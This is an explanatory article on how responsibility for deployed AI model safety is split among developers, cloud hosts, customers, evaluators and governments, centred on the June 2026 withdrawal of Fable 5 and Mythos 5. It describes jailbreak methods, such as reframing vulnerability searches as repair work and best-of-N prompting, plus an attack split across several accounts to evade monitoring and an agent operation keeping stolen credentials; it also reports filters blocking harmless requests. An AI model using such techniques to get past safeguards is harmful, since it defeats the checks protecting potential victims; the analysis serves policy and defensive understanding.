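# Divided responsibility for the safety of deployed AI models

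## The parties and what each knows and controls

Several organisations share responsibility for the safety of an AI model in public use. The company that trained the model decides when to release it and what it should refuse to do. Other companies host the model, build products on it or test it, while governments set rules for it and often buy it. These parties have different evidence and tolerate different amounts of risk, and one party can often take a step that the others cannot. The fullest documented case is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic, in June 2026, but responsibility is divided in the same way in ordinary uses.

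In this hypothetical example, a bank's programmers use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market), to review code before it goes into the payment system. The bank pays for access through Bedrock instead of buying it from Anthropic. Bedrock is a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers models from many companies. The arrangements described for AWS are real, as of November 2026.

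### One request, there and back

An employee selects a code change and asks the bank's review tool to check it for security flaws. The tool, which the bank's own engineers wrote, adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the employee never sees. These instructions cover which coding rules apply and which kinds of problem to report. The tool then sends the code, the question and the system prompt to Bedrock.

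Bedrock first compares the bank's settings with the model's requirements. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Fable 5.2 runs only for customers who let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them, unless AWS has approved an exemption. If the bank has set its account to store nothing and has no exemption, Bedrock rejects the request with an error. Anthropic sets this condition, but AWS enforces it and reviews the prompts and answers.

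If the settings match, the request goes to a copy of the model that AWS runs. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one deployment account per developer in each region and copies the model it receives from the developer into that account. The developer has no access to the account, the logs, or what customers type and receive. AWS may also run automated checks on both requests and answers. The bank's tool then displays the answer, and the employee decides whether to accept the change.

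Nobody at Anthropic has seen the code, and nobody at Amazon has either, unless a reviewer at AWS has opened the record. Anthropic influenced the answer only through its earlier decisions in training the model and setting the conditions for hosting it.

### Five kinds of party, and some that are several at once

Anthropic is the developer here, the company that trains a model and decides on its release and built-in safeguards. AWS is the cloud provider, which hosts models and sells access to them. The bank is the customer. Two other kinds of party, outside evaluators and governments, play no part in handling the request. Outside evaluators test models or safeguards that they didn't build. METR, an American nonprofit, is a private evaluator, while the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are public ones.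 These two public evaluators are also part of their governments, so the categories overlap.

These roles overlap elsewhere too. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected over 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. The resulting network contains about 9,700 organisations, many of them in more than one role. Amazon, for example, hosts Anthropic's models, is one of the 36 major model providers from which the mapping started, and agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. So the bank's cloud provider is also an investor in the developer and a rival to it. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and found 45 correct in every detail and one definitely wrong. They could not fully check the other four. The network leaves out private deals, so the real overlap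 is probably larger.

A cloud provider can be both an investor in the developer of a model it hosts and a competitor of that developer. An investor has a reason to overlook faults in the model and a competitor has a reason to find them, so it is hard to say which way the provider will be biased. Its assessment of the model therefore needs supporting evidence, since guessing at its motives is little help in judging that assessment.

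Governments hold roles that can conflict. The US government tests frontier models through CAISI, makes rules that affect their developers, and buys the models for its own departments. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over which of them should set the terms of use on safeguards against mass surveillance, with a $200 million contract at risk. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can switch suppliers, as any customer can, but it can also change the rules under which the supplier operates. If it restricts a model on safety grounds, it may also be taking a tool away from its own staff.

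### The model, the system and the way it arrives

Fable 5.2 is a model, meaning a trained network, which in practice is a very large set of numbers called weights. The bank's review tool is a system, meaning something built around a model to do a job. It includes the system prompt, the connection to the bank's code and the rule about who must approve a change. It is easy to confuse the model with the system when asking whether "the AI" is safe.

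The EU's AI Act reflects this distinction by defining a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into many downstream systems. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain how this affects testing. Someone testing a tool made for one task knows the inputs and the expected outputs, can measure how often the tool is right, and can expect a second tester to get the same figure. A general-purpose model has no single task to test against, so evaluators test broad capabilities such as reasoning, and those scores often have only a tenuous link to performance in a particular job. The model that reviews the bank's code may draft contracts or write children's stories elsewhere, and each use can go wrong in quite different ways.

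Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus much more on uses and their effects than on models. That seems right for a missed flaw, the risk that worries the bank most, because the damage depends on what the code does and who else checks it. It seems less right for deliberate misuse, because a model that can help someone write an attack brings that ability to every product built on it, and the products differ only in how well they restrict it.

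Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that assurances about separately tested components may not hold for the combination, because testers may have examined each component against a different threat.

Who can see and change what depends largely on how the model reaches the customer. If the bank bought access directly from the developer, the developer's servers would receive every request, and the developer could adjust the model or its filters centrally or close a single account. This bank instead goes through a cloud company, which holds the running copy of the model and the bank's account. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The bank could run such a model on its own machines and keep its code in the building, which banks find attractive. But the developer could no longer watch for misuse or recall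 the copies, and anyone with the weights could try to train the refusals out of the model. Wang and colleagues note that such retraining requires no knowledge of how the original model was built, and that the original builders need not know what the retraining is for.

### Safeguards and ways around them

A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use of a model. Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights, so that it declines certain requests. The rest operate outside the model and include filters, limits on who may have an account, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. "Classifier" usually means a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defines a classifier only as an algorithm that assigns a text a type of harm and a level of confidence. Under that definition, someone still has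 to decide how much confidence is enough to act on.

The bank's request, "Find the security flaws in this code," makes the decision awkward because a thief with a stolen copy of the code would ask the same thing. A classifier strict enough to stop the thief will sometimes also stop a conscientious reviewer.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. Many people use the word for anything that draws out a single answer the developer did not intend, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Once its discoverer has published it, other people can use it without any skill of their own. Percy and d’Avila Garcez cite jailbreaking as one reason to hold users accountable alongside developers, since the user is actively defeating precautions someone else took.

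### Who sees what

For the bank's deployment, the division is roughly as follows. The two columns on the consequences of error are inferences from each party's position.

| Party | Can observe | Cannot observe | Can change | Loses if too lenient | Loses if too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Training, its own test results, use of its direct service as far as its terms allow | The bank's prompts and code on Bedrock; what the bank does with an answer | The model, its trained refusals, the conditions for hosting it | Reputation, and perhaps damages, after a serious misuse | Sales, and customers who move to a rival |
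| Cloud provider (AWS) | The bank's account and settings; stored prompts and answers when it reviews them | How the developer trained the model; the bank's purpose, beyond what the text reveals | Hosting, access, its own abuse checks | Trust in its service; clean-up after abuse on its machines | Fees, and customers who wanted the model |
| Customer (the bank) | Its code, its system prompt, the answers, the failures that come to light | The weights, confidential test results, other customers' incidents | The tool, its permissions, human checks, the choice of model | Money and customer data; trouble with its regulator | Faster reviews, and flaws the model would have caught |
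| Outside evaluator (METR, CAISI, UK AISI) | The model's behaviour in the tests its access permits | The bank's system and everyday traffic | Its own tests and findings | Credibility, when a harm it missed appears | Credibility, and perhaps the developer's cooperation |
| Government | What companies must report or agree to share; results from public evaluators; its own use | Most private use and most internal testing | Law, enforcement, its own purchases | Public safety and public confidence | Economic benefit, and tools its own departments use |

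The bank sees the consequences of using the model better than any other party, but knows less about the model itself than most of the others. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) discuss a regulated firm in almost exactly this position, at the far end of a chain of suppliers. They give three reasons why the firm may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. A supplier may know about the risk and not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may also have created the risk without noticing. Finally, the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only in use.

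The last of these might arise at the bank if the system prompt tells the model to skip matters of style and the model treats a missing security check as a matter of style. Anthropic has never seen the prompt, and the bank has no particular reason to expect the mistake. More disclosure would not have helped much, because neither party knew of the problem before the tool went into service.

### The problem of many hands

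Suppose the tool passes a flawed change, the employee approves it, and thieves use the flaw to empty accounts at the bank. Under the August 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer, here the bank, is responsible for what it and its users put into Bedrock and for the content they generate with it. This assigns responsibility between the bank and AWS, but it doesn't show that only the bank was at fault.

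The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that the two usual answers, hierarchical and collective responsibility, both distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to keep assessing the responsibility of individuals.

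Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An act or omission is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. At the bank, nearly everyone meets this test, including the people who trained the model, the engineer who wrote the system prompt, and the employee who clicked "approve". Meeting it does not make someone the main cause, so responsibility depends mostly on whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, and Thompson applies both excuses strictly.

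Ignorance does not excuse a party that was negligent in not knowing. An executive can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the bank is not excused because it did not expect a model to miss a flaw, and Anthropic is not excused because it did not expect a customer to rely on a review. Nor is a party excused because someone else would have done the same thing. AWS might say that another cloud provider would have hosted the model, but that provider could use the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible.

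Thompson still grants that the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's faults. He proposes appointing people in advance to oversee the structure and get its defects repaired, so that it is clear whom to blame if they do not. They must be independent and know the organisation well, which is difficult because such knowledge tends to come from friendly insiders. In his examples, an official body can investigate and redesign the structure. But only a government has authority over Anthropic, AWS and the bank, and the government is itself a party.

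The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her argument. She found the problem at four levels: no one in a company makes all the decisions about its software, separate groups write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail as well as code. She also observed that the most visible cause of a mishap is often not where anyone made the important decision. At the bank, everyone will notice a wrong answer and an employee's click, but the decision that mattered may have been a manager's, months earlier, to drop the second human reviewer.

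Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, since the ready-made model that a customer builds on was itself made by many people. They are still fairly hopeful, and regard tracing a harm through such components as a solvable technical problem.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues define accountability as an arrangement in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. This requires knowing who did what, but they argue that each party in a chain of suppliers often knows only the firms it deals with directly and perhaps the firms those deal with. They call this limit the accountability horizon.

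The bank's chain is short, and all the parties in it are known. It would be longer if the bank bought its review tool from a software firm instead of writing one. That firm may add its own system prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, points out that each organisation in the chain can see only the prompts it contributed. The bank would then be judging answers without knowing all the instructions that shaped them.

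Cobbe and colleagues conclude from the horizon that risk assessment is arguably the wrong basis for governing these chains, because in many cases nobody knows enough about both how the model was made and how it is used. This probably goes too far in the bank's case. Its engineers can plant known flaws in old code and count how many the tool finds, without access to the weights. This test would reveal common failures, but little about rare ones or about what a determined attacker could make the model do.

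The bank's case also suggests that "horizon" covers two limits, one on knowing who the customers are and one on seeing their prompts. Anthropic knows that AWS has customers and could presumably learn who many of them are, but it can't see their prompts. Terms of service set that second limit and can change it. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock customers had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. By November, AWS was reviewing Fable 5 traffic itself and sharing nothing with Anthropic.

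Letting the developer see more exposes the bank's confidential code to one more company, so the bank has good reason to prefer the later arrangement, but Anthropic can learn less under it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) recommended that developers tell the firms using their models about intended uses, and that those firms report back on actual effects so that developers can adjust. On Bedrock as it stood in November 2026, Anthropic would learn about the missed flaw only if someone at the bank or AWS chose to tell it.

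## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By about 10 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it had switched both off for every user because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. The department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call this episode the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Much of the reporting on the two decisive days, June 11 and 12, theirs included, relies on anonymous sources.

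### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 ran without the filters against hacking, and at launch only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations that look for and repair flaws in important software before attackers find them. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

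In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early sessions never set off this fallback. It also admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal, and it required business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

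US officials knew that the release was coming. A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company gave several notices of the planned date and that the government did not object. A person close to the company goes further in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, and says that the government helped to test Fable 5 and approved it. Both claims come from unnamed people on Anthropic's side. On the record, Anthropic says only that it worked with the US government, among others, to test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

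Trust between officials and Anthropic was already low. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The firm named in press accounts has denied having any. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials wanted to restrict the model before anyone at Amazon had tested its public version.

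### What testers had found before launch

UK AISI had already bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards when the model went on sale, according to AISI's own summary in the *System Card*. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computers, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes also got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row as an agent. The testers could not reliably get it to complete a long task, and they were still trying on release day. They warned against treating the time they took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because the testing period was short and they had to adapt their methods.

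Other testers had less success. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of effort, and produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. However, the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, and they could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic also tested several models with an automated attacker, which tried to get each model to do a set of short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

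These results support Anthropic's view that Fable 5 was harder to misuse than its predecessors. They fit less well with its stated expectation that the filters would hold for several days against top experts, since UK AISI had a partial success within hours. Anthropic did mention in its launch post that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company wrote only that no tester had found one, which was accurate but omitted the institute's progress.

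### Amazon's report

The most detailed public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling software vulnerabilities, who read it at Anthropic's request. According to her article for Luta Security, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. It complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair, and they then turned its output into test scripts in several manual steps. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the company's first statement.

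A bank that uses a model to review its payment code would routinely make much the same requests. The report therefore showed that a filter had failed to block content it was meant to block, but did not establish how dangerous that content was.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all developers. Herrera and Nolan attribute this to two people familiar with Amazon.

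Axios' sources give a more urgent account, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report of a national security threat, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios does not name the other companies or describe their evidence. They may have tested the model themselves, or they may have heard about Amazon's result, in which case all the calls were based on the same finding.

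Amazon did not confirm any of this in its public statement. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that Amazon does not share the details. By then, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so a call that damaged Anthropic would also have hurt Amazon.

### The demand and the letter

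The two sides disagree about when the government first raised the matter with Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without offering details. Herrera and Nolan's source on Anthropic's side also says there was no warning before the ultimatum. All these sources are anonymous.

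David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's version under his own name. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused, according to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). But a developer can hardly train, test and install a new filter in 90 minutes, and Anthropic's eventual fix reached the public more than two weeks later. If the 1 pm call went as Anthropic's source describes, officials were in practice asking for a withdrawal. Starting the talks earlier would have given Anthropic more time to consider a pause, but probably not enough to fix the vulnerability.

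The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person" (NewsTimes, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. According to Reuters, which saw a copy, he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

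Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Lutnick had identified the people he feared but had not explained what the models would let them do. Anthropic also said that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis of the order. On Friday evening, therefore, the company probably had the relevant document but had to guess that it described the concern Anthropic needed to address. Its customers had no warning before the models were withdrawn.

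### From foreign nationals to everyone

American citizens were formally still allowed to use both models, but the "deemed export" rule was an obstacle in practice. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A French engineer in Boston was therefore barred from using the models, just like one in Paris, and so were Anthropic's own foreign employees, unless they held permanent residence.

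The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would not have identified a foreign engineer working in Boston. Business customers would have made the task even harder. A bank with a review tool built on Fable 5, for example, would have had to separate its programmers by citizenship before any of them used it again. Facing the threat of criminal penalties for a mistake, Anthropic cut off access for all users.

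Commerce's power to demand this is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets the department impose a licence requirement simply by informing a company of it, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

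As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, that regulation deals with military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The essay's main objection is that answering a user's question does not "export" Fable 5, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce itself held in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

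The department could reply that access does give away the technology, because a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. The essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software, where the rules do not count handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though skilled people can sometimes work backwards from it to its source code.

The government also has a case. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's text was public, also found the legal framework plausible on its face and thought it applied most clearly to the weights. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a request, so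 a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it probably would not have needed to do if the law already covered it. The government's argument is therefore good for controlling the weights but weak for cutting off ordinary users. Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the order took effect regardless of whether it would have survived in court.

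### Eighteen days offline

Government users lost access along with everyone else. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos model, was among those cut off. The agency had reportedly lobbied for export controls. About 200 firms had Mythos access through Glasswing at the time. Fable 5's customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect, but they had no transition period.

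Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that more than 40 security specialists had signed an open letter to the administration by Sunday evening, and Reuters soon counted more than 80. The signatories argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models shared the flaw Amazon had flagged. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that the other signatories had not read the report. The letter is therefore weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence that defenders valued the models.

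Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, and by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 18, four members of the House sent Lutnick a letter asking which tests had led to the order, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

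On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to a list of approved organisations, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Officials may have trusted a vetted list of users more than they trusted any filter, which would explain why Mythos 5 came back first even though it lacks the kind of filters reportedly bypassed in Fable 5. The new letter also covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic itself, so nobody had to check their nationality.

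According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) could not establish what steps the company had taken to earn that credit.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own website and services on July 1. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were promised access "as quickly as possible" but were given no date. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of the Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

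Some of the damage outlasted the order. According to an article in Lawfare, the lost trust among users in other countries will probably be hard to repair. The article cites a Japanese laboratory that was soon advertising its model as free of export-control risk, and Palantir, an American defence contractor, which advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". OpenAI, which was not a party to the dispute, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners.

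### Four accounts of the same finding

| Party | View of the bypass | View of the response | Who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Narrow; it turned up minor flaws that other public models also find | A finding of this kind does not justify a recall; the government should act through a fair statutory process | The company, in public posts; unnamed sources for the phone calls |
| Government | Serious; it opened up dangerous hacking abilities | Anthropic should have fixed the flaw or paused access | Sacks and Lutnick by name; otherwise unnamed officials and a source close to the government |
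| Amazon | Worth raising with Anthropic and with officials | No public view | A company statement that confirms nothing; unnamed sources for the rest |
| Katie Moussouris | Normal defensive work that should not count as a bypass | Commerce should lift the controls; a fix would weaken the model for defenders | Herself, by name |

Moussouris is the best source on what the report contained. She read it, she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had seen the report. Her account also covers what Amazon's researchers did with the opening they found, and a determined attacker might have done more with it.

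The harshest criticism of Anthropic comes from the anonymous source close to the government, who told Axios that the company was "overly confident". According to the source, Anthropic dismissed the report as isolated and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the flaw or pause access. The account from Anthropic's side partly matches this. The company argued in calls with officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same, and it kept Fable 5 running until the letter came. But Moussouris's article suggests that Anthropic had sent her the report for an outside opinion before the order, in which case it did not simply dismiss the finding. It seems more likely that Anthropic examined the report, concluded that the risk was small, and overestimated how much weight officials would give its conclusion.

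The official explanation has also shifted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. He also said that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to, since letters of this kind do not go through the process for licence applications. His answer does not settle the question the four House members had asked, which was about the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

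Kessler could be right about the phone call. The NSA's reported lobbying suggests that officials were worried about Mythos-class models well before Jassy called. UK AISI's findings, which involved openly offensive requests and which Anthropic had published on launch day, were already a better reason to doubt Fable 5's safeguards than the Amazon report.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic based its defence on tests of other models. It gave them the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried succeeded at the single demonstration of an exploit. These included the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as Sonnet 4.6, three versions of Opus, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

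If Anthropic's test results are right, the report did not show Fable 5 giving anyone an ability they lacked before. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome, but Moussouris's description of the tasks makes the results believable, since much of the material was code with publicly known flaws.

However, every model in the comparison passed, down to the smallest, so the test was too easy to rank them or to show whether the same technique would have worked on a task that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability. Fully supporting that claim would require trying the technique on hard tasks and seeing it fail, but the published comparison covers only the tasks in the report. The officials were worried about the model behind the filter. One of them told Axios that other companies' models did not count as threats because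 they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. That judgement is about ability and hardly depends on what Amazon's researchers happened to extract.

### The safety margin and the price of the fix

Anthropic also argues that the bypassed block was never protecting anything dangerous. Its classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as an order to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could serve either attack or defence. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through by mistake. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A jailbreak can get through the margin and still be stopped before it reaches anything harmful, and Anthropic says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June was of this minor kind.

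The design is sensible, but it makes bypasses hard to interpret. Outsiders who see a refusal and a way around it cannot tell whether the blocked request lay in the margin or nearer the core. Anthropic can tell, but it also drew the boundaries, and it was classifying a finding that had just led to the loss of its best product. Its explanation gives the search for security vulnerabilities as an example of an *ambiguous* request, and finding vulnerabilities is what the model did for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic allows that a minor jailbreak will sometimes involve ambiguous requests, so the explanation does not contradict itself, but the Amazon case is closer to the boundary than the phrase "routine defensive cybersecurity work" suggests.

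Anthropic changed the model anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give too little information to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this known technique and does not measure how well the classifier would block new ones.

A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's own comparison, could find the same vulnerabilities. The user may therefore get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's filters catch the request. The new classifier addressed the government's complaint about Fable 5, but if Anthropic's tests are sound, it probably did little to keep this particular help from attackers.

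Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, made on the day the controls ended, and CAISI was part of the department Anthropic had been negotiating with. If the paraphrase is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had on the day of the order. That is awkward for Kessler, who named CAISI as the place where the department assesses such risks. Anthropic does not say when the tests took place, so the researchers may have formed this opinion only after the order.

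Anthropic says that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. For a customer like the bank, this meant that more of its ordinary debugging questions would go to the weaker model. In June Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The block rate is evidence against the first claim, at least for the exact technique, while Anthropic's admission that more harmless requests are flagged supports the second. On July 2, the day after the return, Moussouris published a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

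## Who stores and reads the usage data

Before Fable 5, the bank in the earlier example could have used Claude models on Bedrock without anyone storing its prompts or answers. Many regulated firms want this arrangement, called zero data retention. Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models in June 2026, arguing that some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. By November it had relaxed this policy considerably, letting eligible customers keep the records themselves while automated systems searched them.

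### An attack in harmless pieces

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a simple example of such misuse, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record treats the four-hundredth attempt like the first. Larger operations are harder to spot. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites one, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

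Suppose an attacker wants the salary records of a company that uses a little-known payroll program. The attacker has access to two accounts on Bedrock and one on Google Cloud. The first Bedrock account is the bank's, which the attacker entered with a key stolen from a programmer. The second belongs to a shell software consultancy that the attacker set up. The Google Cloud account belongs to a retailer, and the attacker entered it with another stolen key.

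The attacker uses the bank's account to ask the model to repair the payroll program's login code, and the repair reveals where the flaw was. The attacker uses the consultancy's account to ask for a test that confirms whether a running copy has the flaw, and the retailer's account to ask for a script that compresses a payroll database and copies it to outside storage. Programmers ask for repairs, tests and backups every day, so a filter would be unlikely to stop any of these requests. They are suspicious because they all concern the same obscure program in the same week, and only someone who can compare their text will notice this.

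Who could notice depends on where the records are. The table assumes that all three accounts have the same terms.

| Party | Nobody stores text | The developer stores all text | Each cloud provider stores its own customers' text | Each customer stores its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At most, the results of its filters | All three accounts | No text | No text |
| AWS | At most, the results of its filters | The bank and the consultancy, if it keeps a copy | The bank and the consultancy | Its software can search both accounts; its staff cannot read them |
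| Google | At most, the results of its filters | The retailer, if it keeps a copy | The retailer | Its software can search the account; its staff cannot read it |
| The bank and the retailer | Their own records, if they keep any | Their own records, if they keep any | Their own records, if they keep any | Their own account and any alert about it |
| The consultancy (the attacker) | Its own requests | Its own requests | Its own requests | Its own requests and any alert about them |

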